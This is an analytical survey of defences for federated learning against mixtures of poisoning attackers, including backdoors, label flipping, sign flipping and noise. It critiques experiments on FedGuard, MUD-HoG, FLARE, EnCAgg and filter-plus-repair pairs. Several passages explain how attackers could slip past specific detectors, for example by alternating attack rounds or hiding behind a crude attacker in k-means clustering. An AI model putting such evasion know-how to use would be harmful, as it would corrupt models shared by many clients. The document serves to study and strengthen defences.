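Here $u_i$ is the total variation distance between the new attack and practised attack $i$, and $u_0$ is the distance between the new attack and the average of all the practised ones. Each attack determines how likely each course of training is, leaving aside the server's own choices. The distance is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two attacks, and it runs from 0 for identical attacks to 1 for attacks that share no possible course of training. $G$ limits the size of the policy's gradient, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $H$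 is the number of rounds.

The CIFAR-10 simulations use $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=500$, which makes the factor before the last distance 99.3. If the reward in each round lies between 0 and 1, 99.3 is also the highest total the server can get, so any score satisfies the inequality when that distance is 1.

Such distances are easy to reach. Suppose a new attack has a 1% chance in each round of doing something that no practised attack does. The chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is 99.3%, so the distance is at least 0.993. If the server has practised on only one attack at a time, a mixed run is such a case, because IPM and BFL clients will sometimes appear in the same round. The inequality formally covers mixtures, but the experiments have to show whether the defence can handle them.

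### What the learned defence had already seen

For the results in the main table, the server's policy was trained on runs with no attack and runs with IPM, LMP, BFL or DBA. Training therefore covered every component of the two mixtures, though not the mixtures themselves. It also included the pieces of the CIFAR-10 trigger that the DBA clients used. The results show that the policy could combine responses it had already learned, but not that it could handle a mixture containing an attacker absent from training.

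The defence's success depends heavily on what the server knows about the backdoor. Li, Li and colleagues tested this against a stronger backdoor attacker, which itself used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to choose its updates. When the server knew both the trigger and the target label and practised on the clients' real data, it removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. When it knew the label but not the trigger, the attack's success rate still reached nearly 50% by the end of training. When it knew the trigger but not the label, results were unstable because the defence policy sometimes protected the wrong label.

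A more realistic version reconstructed likely triggers with Neural Cleanse and reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%. It also used gradient inversion to reconstruct clients' training images from their updates. Li, Li and colleagues blurred these images to protect privacy, but a server that can reconstruct private images already defeats the main purpose of federated learning. Secure aggregation exists partly to prevent such reconstruction.

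Accuracy also depends on the size and class balance of the root data. On MNIST under IPM, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.0% when the server had 20 root examples instead of 100, which left two digits with no examples. When 70% of the examples came from one class, accuracy was 75.7%.

The mixed runs also tested only meta-RL, the simpler of the defence's two versions. Meta-RL trains against attackers who follow fixed methods and don't respond to the server's strategy, while the full version, meta-SG, trains against attackers who learn. Against a single untargeted attacker that used reinforcement learning, meta-SG adapted quickly, while meta-RL adapted slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. Li, Li and colleagues report no run in which meta-SG faced a mixture of attackers, or in which the attackers in a mixture adapted to the defence.

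Meta-SG was also tested on MNIST against two new adaptive attacks, where its accuracy was 86.9% and 87.2%, compared with 86.5% against the attack it had trained against. This was a fairly easy test, because one of the new attacks was a restricted form of the training attack, with one adjustable number instead of three. Against DBA on MNIST, the attack success rate was 22.6% with meta-SG and 21.5% with CRFL, a fixed defence that clips the global model's parameters and adds noise to them.

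### Several attackers as one player

The game has a single attacker with a single reward, even when the malicious clients have different goals. In the simulations, all clients under the same attacker also took the same action.

The attackers' joint objective is to minimise the loss on poisoned data minus the loss on ordinary data, and it can improve even when the backdoor clients end up worse off. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on triggered images and 0.9 on ordinary ones, which gives −0.8. If the untargeted attackers then reduce the model to guessing among ten classes, the loss on ordinary images rises to 2.3. With the loss on triggered images unchanged, the objective improves to −2.2. This would be better for a single attacker with both goals, but the real backdoor clients have lost the working model in which they wanted to hide.

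Mixing clean images into the poisoned data doesn't remove the problem. If half of the backdoor group's data are clean, as with DBA, the joint score falls from −0.4 to −1.1, which counts as an improvement, even though the backdoor group's loss more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.2.

Treating the attackers as one player is cautious in that a coordinated group can do at least as well on the joint score as the same clients acting separately. But a server that trains its defence against the joint score may prepare for attackers who sacrifice the model's accuracy, when independent backdoor clients would try to preserve it.

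Later work on adaptive defences still treats the server's task as a series of decisions. *FedStrategist* (2025) argues that the main weakness of fixed rules is that attackers can predict them. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), the server estimates how trustworthy each client is instead of guessing the type of the whole attack. It revises each estimate using the direction and length of the client's updates and their effect on validation data. This seems better suited to independent attackers, since the server can distrust two clients for different reasons without finding one description that fits both.

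### Seven methods in the same round

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) later tested more kinds of attacker in each round, combining a backdoor with label flipping, sign flipping, random parameters, flipped bits, added noise and scaled-down parameters. In the main tests, up to 27 of 30 clients were malicious. Each method was assigned to at least one client, and the remaining malicious clients were given methods at random.

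The defence relies on a few trusted images, about seven for MNIST. The server sends these to every client, and each client adds 100 copies of them to its training data. A model trained this way should be very confident about the images, and tampering tends to reduce that confidence. The server measures the confidence of each client's model on the images and compares it with that of a reference model. A classifier then accepts or rejects the client. The server trains this classifier beforehand on 100 simulated models, some trained honestly and some produced by known attacks.

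The table gives accuracy in per cent with 27 malicious clients and very uneven data. The LFR defence keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on root data. The last row shows plain averaging without an attack.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 27.4 | 46.6 | 0.3 |
| LFR | 9.6 | 9.8 | 86.7 |
| Median | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.3 |
| Bulyan | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
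| FedGuard | 92.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Averaging, no attack | 97.3 | 85.9 | 99.2 |

FedGuard did far better than the other defenses on the first two datasets and about as well as LFR on traffic signs. The comparison puts FLTrust at a disadvantage because it had to evaluate updates with the same tiny set of trusted images.

The median's 64% on MNIST is surprising, because 90% of the clients were malicious and the median has no guarantee when more than half are. The mixture of attacks may explain the result. Clients that add a little noise or poison half of their data probably leave many parameters near honest values, so the middle value can still be reasonable. If all 27 malicious clients had sent the same harmful update, the median would have returned that update. Jiang and colleagues did not run this case as a control, so a test with seven methods may look more severe than it is.

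They also suggest that attackers can help each other by accident. If the server repeatedly accepts updates with small distortions, the global model gets worse. Honest clients then make unusually large corrections, which look suspicious, so the server more readily accepts a different kind of attacker. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. In a ten-round test with one honest client and seven attackers, Bulyan chose the client with added noise nine times, the client with scaled-down parameters once, and the honest client never. That fits the first step of the explanation, but one selection of the second attacker is too little to show that the first had helped it.

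Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy and wrongly accepted clients, but not attack success. This hardly matters for FedGuard in the ten-round test, because it rejected the backdoor client every time, leaving it no chance to plant a backdoor. FLTrust also rejected that client every time, but in the meta-Stackelberg study it let the BFL backdoor through completely. The two studies differ in their root data, their datasets and how uneven the honest clients were, so FLTrust's result in Jiang and colleagues' later test doesn't show that it can recognise backdoors.

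The server sends the trusted images to every client, so a backdoor client could train carefully on them and poison the rest of its data. Its confidence on the trusted images might then look normal. This attack would be a harder test of FedGuard than adding an eighth method.

Other recent mixtures, including the one Wang and colleagues tested, contain no backdoor clients. In the "double attack" of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), half of the malicious clients reverse their gradients in the second round, and the other half attack with random parameters in the fifth. The same study has a separate attack, described as a backdoor, in which clients put a black square on their images and give them random labels. Because the square isn't tied to a chosen label, this is closer to an untargeted attack, and an attack success rate would mean little.

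## Experiments with detectors that must recognise several kinds of attacker

Some servers try to identify malicious clients and drop their updates, instead of limiting the effect of any single update. Against a mixture of attackers, the server must recognise several kinds of behaviour in the same round. It can compare each client with its own past behaviour, or check how each client's model behaves on data the server knows. Both approaches did well against the mixtures their designers chose. However, none of these tests measured whether a backdoor survived, and the latest detector for attackers who change their behaviour has been tested against only one attack method at a time.

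### Why one measure of similarity is not enough

Suppose the model has two parameters. Four honest clients send (1, 0.3), (1, −0.3), (1.3, 0) and (0.7, 0), whose average is (1, 0). Four pairs of malicious clients join them.

| Clients | Updates | Cosine with honest average | Distance from honest average | Distance to nearest client of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | As above | 0.96 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
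| Sign flipping | (−1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3) | −0.96 | 2.02 | 0.60 |
| Added noise | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | 0.45 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Label flipping, same target | (0.8, 0.6) twice | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Careful | (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, −0.2) | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

A server that rejects updates with negative cosine similarity catches only the sign flippers. Rejecting distant updates catches both the sign flippers and the noisy pair. A tighter distance limit would catch the label flippers too, but on non-IID data it would start to exclude honest clients. FoolsGold, which penalises clients whose updates resemble each other, catches the label flippers but favours the noisy pair, because their updates differ more than the honest ones do. The careful pair's updates are closer to the honest average than any honest client's.

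In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) tested Krum with five malicious clients out of ten, one attack at a time. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.5% under both sign flipping and added noise. Under label flipping, it swung sharply from round to round and averaged 48.7%, almost exactly half of the 97.6% reached without an attack. Krum probably picked an honest update in about half of the rounds and one trained on flipped labels in the rest, because the label flippers' updates were at least as similar to each other as the honest clients' updates were.

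The geometric median had the opposite weakness in Wang and colleagues' single-attack tests. With 5 of 20 clients malicious, it kept 96.8% accuracy under label flipping but only 21.6% under bit flipping. An update's length is not a reliable general clue either, because *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that even among backdoors, different kinds of defence stop different attacks.

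### MUD-HoG: two histories and four tests

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used a different measure for each kind of client. Its detector, MUD-HoG, also looks for honest clients with poor data, such as blurred photos from a cheap camera. The server keeps these clients but gives their updates less weight, because they may hold examples that no other client has.

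For each client $i$, the server stores a short history $s_i$, which is the average of its last three updates, and a long history $h_i$, which is the sum of all its past updates:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=\tau-3}^{\tau-1}\Delta_{t,i},\qquad h_i=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\Delta_{t,i}$$

Here $\tau$ is the current round. The short history smooths out random variation in single rounds, and the long history reveals a weak but steady pull towards a target. Over 36 rounds, such a pull adds up to 36 times its original size, while independent random variation grows only about sixfold. But the pull of an honest client's unusual data adds up in the same way.

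After three rounds of ordinary averaging, the server runs four tests in a fixed order.

1. Sign flipping: it takes the coordinate-wise median of all short histories and flags every client whose short history has a negative cosine with it.
2. Added noise: it groups the remaining short histories by how densely they lie together, using a method called DBSCAN. It then sorts the clients in the smaller group by their distance from the median of the larger one, finds the largest gap and flags everyone beyond its midpoint. With distances of 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 5.1 and 5.4, the limit would be 3.7.
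3. Label flipping: it splits the remaining long histories into exactly two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and flags the smaller group.
4. Poor data: it computes the cosine between each remaining short history and their median, again looks for the largest gap, and halves the weight of the clients below it.

A client must fail in two consecutive rounds before the server firmly treats it as malicious. The order of the tests matters because noisy updates could dominate the third test's two-way split, leaving the label flippers in the same group as the honest clients.

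Gupta and colleagues ran 40 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 5 to 19 of them malicious. The largest mixture had six clients adding noise, five flipping signs and eight flipping labels, alongside four honest clients with poor data and 17 ordinary ones. In one series of runs, the label flippers turned a single class into another, such as 1s into 7s, and in the other they turned three classes into one. Each run therefore mixed three of the four attack types listed in the paper.

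With 11 attackers, the reported detection rates were between 85% and 90%. Training lasted 40 rounds and the server could not confirm an attacker before round 4, so the highest possible rate was 90%. A rate of 87.5% corresponds to detection from round 5, and 85% to detection from round 6. The server apparently found every attacker by round 6 and kept finding them afterwards, so the rates were below 100% because of delay rather than missed attackers. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many honest clients the server wrongly rejected.

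As the number of attackers rose from 5 to 19, MUD-HoG's accuracy fell by about half a point on MNIST and by 0.7 to 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, while the geometric median's fell by 9 to 13 points. But MUD-HoG never beat the second-best method by more than 1.28 points on MNIST (Multi-Krum) or 1.47 points on Fashion-MNIST (the median). Identifying each kind of attacker therefore added little accuracy compared with a rule that does not identify attackers. Overall accuracy understates the benefit, though, because misclassifying every 1 as a 7 lowers it by at most about 11 points on MNIST. MUD-HoG also did better than Multi-Krum and FoolsGold on the classes under attack.

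The mixture may have made detection easier. Nineteen attackers are nearly half of 40 clients, but no more than eight of them shared a target. If all 19 had flipped the same labels, the third test would have had to separate groups of 19 and 21, and a few errors could have reversed the result. Gupta and colleagues did not run this comparison. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (2022) came closer, with four clients sending noise in one experiment, and two sending noise while two flipped labels in another.

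The third test rejects honest clients when nobody flips labels, because k-means always produces two groups and the server rejects the smaller one. These experiments could not reveal this flaw because every run had at least three label flippers. Two sets of label flippers with different targets could also cause trouble, because the server would need a third group to separate both from the honest clients.

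Gupta and colleagues excluded backdoors and assumed that malicious clients attack in every round. The second assumption matters for the sign test. Suppose a client's honest update is always $g$, but the client sends $-g$ every other round. The average of its last three updates then alternates between $-g/3$ and $g/3$, so the client fails the test every other round but never twice in a row. This client does little damage because its honest rounds undo its attacks, but a client with a better plan could exploit the same weakness in the test.

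### FedGuard: confidence on known images

In the FedGuard detector of Jiang and colleagues, the server checks how confident each client's model is about the shared trusted images, rather than comparing clients with each other. It prepares the classifier for this check before training begins.

1. It selects the trusted seed images, which make up 0.01% of the full dataset.
2. It trains simulated clients on copies of them, some honestly and some with known attacks, and picks one honest model as the reference.
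3. It compares each simulated model with the reference and calculates two features from their confidence scores.
4. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes, to separate honest from malicious models by these features.

During real training, the server calculates the same features for each submitted model and averages only the models the classifier accepts. If the classifier rejects them all, the server keeps the model with the smallest first feature.

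For $N$ seed images and $L$ classes, let $p_n$ be the client model's list of confidence scores for image $n$, $q_n$ the reference model's list, and $y_n$ the correct class. The features are

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|p_n-q_n\|^2,\qquad \text{TCD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|p_n(y_n)-q_n(y_n)|$$

MSE covers all classes, while TCD covers only the correct one. Suppose that for one image the reference gives the correct digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. An honest client's model that gives the correct digit 0.82 and each of the others 0.02 has an MSE of 0.0009 and a TCD of 0.09. A ruined model that gives every digit 0.1 has an MSE of 0.073 and a TCD of 0.81.

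The main test, with seven attack methods and 27 of 30 clients malicious, also had a version with evenly distributed data. FedGuard's accuracy there was 96.2% on MNIST, 87.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.8% on traffic signs. LFR, which keeps the updates that do best on the trusted images, also reached 97.8% on traffic signs. Jiang and colleagues gave LFR the correct number of attackers, so it kept three updates per round. Perhaps both methods accepted exactly the three honest clients in every round. If so, checking the loss on about five images worked as well as using the trained classifier.

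A smaller test on MNIST had one honest client and seven attackers, each using a different method. The table shows the number of rounds, out of ten, in which each defence accepted each attacker, and the accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Label flipping | Backdoor | Sign flipping | Random parameters | Bit flipping | Added noise | Scaled-down parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
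| FLTrust | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 57.9 |
| LFR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9.5 |
| FedGuard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.8 |

Counting errors is a poor way to compare these defences. FLTrust accepted attackers 30 times and still had the second-best accuracy, while LFR did so only five times and was no more accurate than guessing. LFR keeps one update per round when seven of eight clients are malicious, so a single mistake lets the attacker determine the whole result. FLTrust rescales every update and averages several, which reduces the effect of each mistake. The median accepts everyone by design, so its row of tens does not measure its ability to detect attackers.

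FedGuard's own accuracy is hard to explain. Jiang and colleagues divided the data so unevenly that nearly all images of a digit should go to one client. With eight clients, each would typically hold one or two digits. The seven trusted images could add at most seven more digits, with one image of each. Yet a model must recognise at least nine digits to reach 84.8% accuracy, because the eight most common make up only 81.5% of the standard MNIST test images. The honest client probably held much more varied data than the description implies, which would have made the task easier.

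### How much FedGuard's comparison can show

The comparison with Bulyan and the median is weak evidence about mixtures, because malicious clients outnumbered honest ones. Kritharakis and colleagues left Bulyan out of their tests because it requires at least $4f+3$ clients for $f$ attackers. Seven attackers would need 31 clients, and 27 would need 111. Even in FedGuard's 30-client setting, no run with all seven attack methods could meet this condition. *FedUP* (2025) notes that many detectors that compare clients with each other need an honest majority, as the median does.

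Two of the attacks have misleading names. Jiang and colleagues call one "Lie", after *A Little Is Enough*, but it adds random noise instead of choosing a shared shift that stays within the range of honest updates. Their "Krum attack" multiplies the client's parameters by 0.5, while the original solves an optimisation problem to defeat the server's aggregation rule. So although the mixture has seven methods, it lacks the careful attackers that are hardest for similarity-based detectors to catch.

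The classifier may also have been trained on the same attacks used to test it. Jiang and colleagues report no test that left one of the seven attacks out of the simulation. The simulated clients train only on copies of the trusted images, so a simulated label flipper has to mislabel those images. A real one could mislabel only its private data, which would probably be harder to detect.

The missing attack success rate matters more in the large test than in the small one. Suppose the server accepts the three honest clients and one backdoor client in every round. Its error rate looks excellent at 3.7% (1 of 27 attackers wrongly accepted), even though the backdoor client supplies a quarter of the updates in the average. Main-task accuracy might hardly change.

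### Whether one wrong acceptance leads to another

Jiang and colleagues suggest that attackers help each other by accident through cascading errors. In their account, accepting noisy updates makes honest clients look abnormal later, which lets in a client with scaled-down parameters. They make this claim in the paper's introduction, and none of the experiments isolates the effect.

The eight-client test comes closest, but simpler explanations fit its results. With FLTrust, the server accepted the scaled-down client in all ten rounds, including the first, when no earlier mistake could have affected the honest client. With Bulyan, it accepted this client once, and Jiang and colleagues don't say in which round. Bulyan never chose the honest client, but that client had no other honest client to resemble. Bulyan also relies on Krum's score, which uses the $n-f-2$ nearest updates. With eight clients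 and seven attackers, that number is −1, so the original rule is undefined here.

A direct test would compare two runs that start from the same model and clients. The server would accept the noisy update in the first run and replace it with an honest one in the second. If the claim is right, honest updates in the next round should lie further apart in the first run, and the server should accept the scaled-down client's update more often. Neither measurement appears in the paper.

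One attacker can also hide another within a single round, without any damage to the model beforehand. In the detector of Kritharakis and colleagues, the server measures each client's loss on trusted data, sorts the losses into two groups with k-means, and averages the updates in the low-loss group. Suppose three honest clients have a loss of 0.1 and three label flippers have a loss of 3. K-means separates them correctly. If a client whose random parameters give a loss of 40 replaces one label flipper, the algorithm starts from the lowest and highest losses, 0.1 and 40, and assigns each client to the nearer one. The two remaining label flippers then join the honest group, although the total number of attackers has not changed.

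The detector by Kritharakis and colleagues kept more than 98% accuracy on MNIST with half of the clients malicious, whether those clients used label flipping, sign flipping or noise. The researchers ran each attack separately and on evenly distributed data, so they did not test how the detector handles simultaneous attacks or uneven data. They also assumed far more trusted data than FedGuard does, about 4,000 images for MNIST.

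### Attackers who change their behaviour

A detector that keeps a reputation score for each client needs a rule for how quickly scores can recover. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), 20% of the clients began reversing their gradients in round 10, and their scores fell from 1 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some then behaved honestly around rounds 40 to 50 and regained part of their reputation. The score is a moving average that gives past behaviour a weight of 0.9, and the paper says this is enough to prevent rapid recovery. In the usual form of such an average, though, ten honest rounds with a perfect rating would raise a score from 0.3 to 0.76. The test included no attacks other than gradient reversal.

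*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tested a reputation system against a mixture of attacks. The system gave each client three scores: how well its update agrees with its own past updates, how far it lies from other clients' updates, and how regularly the client takes part and responds. Some attackers misbehaved only 30% of the time. In the mixed setting, about 20 of 100 clients were malicious, with roughly three using each of six attack methods.

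Younesi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of the server's flags that were correct with the share of relevant clients that it found. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Data | Average over six single attacks | Hardest single attack | Mixture of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.900 | 0.826 | 0.904 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.715 | 0.226 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.689 | 0.293 | 0.681 |

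Younesi and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the mixture as the most challenging case. ALIE alone was far harder to detect than the mixture on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The score for the mixture was close to the average of the single attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and much higher than the average on SVHN.

The scores are difficult to interpret. An F1 score for finding malicious clients makes no sense when there are none, yet MNIST without an attack has a score of 0.958. The score therefore probably measures how well the detector identifies honest clients. If so, a server that accepted all 100 clients, 80 of them honest, would score 0.889, almost exactly the result for the mixture on SVHN. The SVHN result could therefore mean good detection with some honest clients wrongly rejected, or hardly any detection.

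Two design choices in FLARE also look risky against mixed attackers. First, the server guesses the predominant attack and gives more weight to the score suited to detecting it. Since the three weights add up to 1, this takes weight away from the scores that might expose the other attackers. Second, a client gains 0.05 reputation for good behaviour and loses 0.15 for suspicious behaviour. By that rule alone, a client that attacks in fewer than one round in four gains reputation on balance, even if the server notices every attack. The tested attackers attacked 30% of the time, just above this limit.

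Other detectors track a client's loss over time. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) looks for losses that stop falling or change abruptly. On MNIST, it reached 84% accuracy under an attack that manipulated losses, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The experiments included only that kind of attack, and a backdoor client whose loss falls normally might go undetected.

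*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assesses clients afresh each round, so it needs no rule for forgiving them. Each attacker decides independently in every round whether to send a poisoned or an honest update, so the number of active attackers varies. The server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest, which it uses as reference points.

1. It projects all updates onto a two-dimensional map that shows the two directions in which they vary most.
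2. It uses the distances between the known honest clients to set a radius, then runs DBSCAN with it. It keeps the group nearest the known clients and, for now, any isolated updates.
3. It draws a new map of the remaining updates. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group, to connect it to honest clients with unusual data.
4. It runs DBSCAN again and averages the real updates in the honest group.

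On CIFAR-10 with 60% of the clients malicious, EnCAgg kept 80% to 82% accuracy under three attacks, about the same as without an attack. FLTrust kept 79% under one of them but fell to about 20% under ALIE and Min-Max. The 60% is an upper limit on the share of clients attacking at once, because some malicious clients behaved honestly in each round. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many attacked on average.

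Zhang and colleagues tested the three attacks separately and included no mixtures or backdoors. The lack of mixtures matters because EnCAgg is designed on the assumption that malicious updates resemble each other, and a mixture may also hide some of them. Suppose three groups of attackers push the model in perpendicular directions, two strongly and one weakly. The two strong attacks determine the directions of the map, so the weak attackers appear in the middle of the honest group. Once the server has removed the strong attackers, the second map should reveal the weak ones. But with the settings used in the paper, DBSCAN needs at least five similar updates to form a group. If each strong attack has only three or four clients, their updates count as isolated, stay in for the second map and can hide the weak attackers again.

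Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that deliberately hides its changes in directions missing from the map. Accuracy with their method was 97.5% when 10% of the clients were malicious and 94.7% when 60% were, while no other method exceeded 76.1% at the higher share. This attacker had to know the detector and the honest updates to find the missing directions. In a mixture of attackers, crude ones could accidentally create such directions for the others.

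## Theory and tests of combined defences

Using several defences at once works against mixed attackers when the defences fail against different attacks and none of them discards what the next one needs. Filtering followed by model repair has the most convincing results so far, but only against one backdoor at a time. Two filters in a row can do worse than either alone. Most tests of combined defences used one kind of attacker per run. The main exception is the tests of a 2024 hybrid defence, which measured attacks only by how much accuracy the model lost.

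### Filtering large deviations and repairing small ones

The theory in *Hammer and Anvil*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, orders backdoors by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones. If $H$ is the set of honest clients and $A$ the set of malicious ones, the deviation is

$$\delta=\Bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{mean}_{i\in H}\Delta_i\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{mean}_{i\in A}\Delta_i\bigr]\Bigr\|$$

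where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance variation in data and training.

Filters such as Krum easily detect large deviations, and rules that limit each client's influence, such as norm bounding, reduce large deviations more than small ones, so small deviations get past both. Repairs, by contrast, work better on small changes to the model, which a little fine-tuning on clean data can undo. Undoing a large change takes so much retraining that the model loses accuracy.

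Suppose a filter stops every deviation above 5 and a repair removes every deviation below 3. Together they miss only deviations between 3 and 5, so a backdoor at 4 survives both. If the repair could remove deviations up to 6, there would be no gap. *Hammer and Anvil* conjectures that a pair of defences with no gap exists. The thresholds come from plausible arguments about outliers and fine-tuning, not from a proof for any particular rule.

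By the same reasoning, some older combinations should fail. Fine-tuning and pruning are both repairs, so combining them still does not defend against large deviations.

### How the pairs did in tests

The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. Their attacker knows the server's rule, the rule's settings and every honest update before it sends its own, which is close to the worst case imaginable. They designed attacks for 13 defences but tested only seven, one of which was their own repair method, so their claim that the attacks beat the other six is a prediction. Of those six, they left four recent filters for future work and skipped two older combinations, arguing that an attack which beats one component would beat the whole combination.

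The repair method fine-tunes the global model on 2,000 clean images, starting with a high learning rate and capping the size of each gradient. Without the cap, training often diverged. The 2,000 images are 4% of the training data, slightly fewer than the 2,400 an average client holds.

The table shows how many attackers it took to break each defence, with and without this repair. The researchers consider a defence broken when the attack success rate is above 50%. Where eight attackers did not break a defence, the last two columns give the results for the strongest setting tested.

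| Filter or rule | Attackers needed, no repair | Attack success, no repair (%) | Attackers needed, with repair | Attack success, with repair (%) | Accuracy, with repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
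| Median of means | 2 | 99.8 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.8 | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

Multi-Metrics scores each client's model by its distances and angles to the others and keeps the best 30%. With median of means, the server splits the clients into random groups, averages the models in each group, and takes the median of those averages. The repair alone failed against a single attacker, with an attack success rate of 87.5%, so the three successful pairs achieved what neither part could alone.

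All three successful pairs use a filter that rejects whole updates, and all three failures use a rule that only limits them. The attack on median of means is hard to reconcile with the theory, because two attackers were enough even though they enlarged their updates far beyond any honest one, which should have made them easy to stop. This result fits the theory only if $\delta$ means the deviation left after the rule has limited it.

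The label "undefeated" for the three successful pairs also depends on the 50% threshold. With Multi-Metrics, the backdoor still worked on more than a third of triggered images. FLAME's pair had the lowest backdoor success rate but also the lowest accuracy, about five points below FLAME alone with eight attackers. On non-IID CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the three pairs were again undefeated, with attack success between 12% and 38%.

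A server can't measure attack success, so it needs another way to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The researchers kept the version of the model with the highest accuracy. In all 12 cases they checked, attack success on that version was below 50%. Selecting by accuracy removes one of the practical problems with hand-tuned defences.

I trust the results less as evidence about an attacker who adapts to the whole pair. The researchers argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the pair, because it makes the largest deviation the filter allows and larger deviations are harder to repair. This holds only if size alone determines how hard a deviation is to repair. One of two equally large deviations could survive fine-tuning better, for example because it changes parameters that clean images barely affect. Neurotoxin, which targets such parameters, succeeded only 3% to 4%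 of the time against the three pairs, but it did not adapt to the filters.

### Why mixed attackers upset the measure

Every malicious client in these experiments worked for the same attacker. The researchers also tested four older backdoor attacks, including DBA and Neurotoxin, one at a time. They report no run in which malicious clients pursued different goals.

This omission matters because $\delta$ is defined using the average malicious update. With the same thresholds of 5 and 3, suppose two attackers each deviate by 4 from the honest average. $\delta$ is 4 if they deviate in the same direction, which correctly places them in the gap, but 0 if they deviate in opposite directions, which makes them look harmless. They are harmless if the server averages both updates, because the deviations cancel. But Krum keeps only one update, and if it comes from either attacker, the model moves by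 4.

An untargeted attacker can distort the measure in another way. If it deviates by $(-10, 0)$ and a backdoor client deviates by $(0, 4)$, their average is $(-5, 2)$ and $\delta$ is 5.4. At that value the filter should stop everything, but it stops only the untargeted attacker. The backdoor client gets through, and its deviation of 4 is too large for the repair.

Measuring deviation separately for each group of attackers that shares a goal would avoid both errors. Pairing a filter with a repair would still make sense, as the meta-Stackelberg study showed with FLTrust and NeuroClip against IPM and BFL.

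### When one filter spoils the next

A second filter needs the clients that the first one rejected, but a repair doesn't, because it works on the model. Suppose 12 honest clients send the values 1 to 12, which average 6.5, for some parameter, and three attackers all send 3. The server can use a trimmed mean that drops the three lowest and three highest values, a filter that keeps the nine values closest together, or the filter followed by the trimmed mean.

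| Defence | Values left to average | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5.33 | 1.17 |
| Filter | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.33 | 3.17 |
| Filter, then trimmed mean | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.50 |

Combining the filter with the trimmed mean does worse than using either alone. The filter rejects six honest clients and no attackers, which raises the attackers' share from 20% to 33%. The trimmed mean then drops the three highest remaining values, although the filter has already removed the highest honest ones.

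Replacing one of the attackers with a crude one that sends 100 weakens the attack without changing the number of attackers. One of the filter's six rejections now removes a real attacker. The combination of filter and trimmed mean returns 3.33, while the trimmed mean alone returns 6.11, so adding the filter still makes the result worse.

Bulyan applies filters in this order. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) tested it alongside each of its two stages in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*. They trained a small ResNet on IID CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of which used ALIE with shifts of different sizes. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.5%. Bulyan's first stage keeps $25-2\times5=15$ clients. For shifts of up to one standard deviation, those 15 included all five attackers and only 10 of the 20 honest clients.

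The last two columns below estimate the share of values in the final average that come from malicious clients. The estimates use the survival rates that Özfatura and colleagues measured and assume that the server trims five values at each end.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Multi-Krum accuracy (%) | Trimmed mean accuracy (%) | Bulyan accuracy (%) | Malicious share, trimmed mean (%) | Malicious share, Bulyan (%) |
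|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 | 33 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 45.2 | 36.4 | 47.4 | 33 | 60 |
| 1 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 21 | 29 |
| 1.5 | 87.4 | 45.1 | 86.5 | 8 | 0 |

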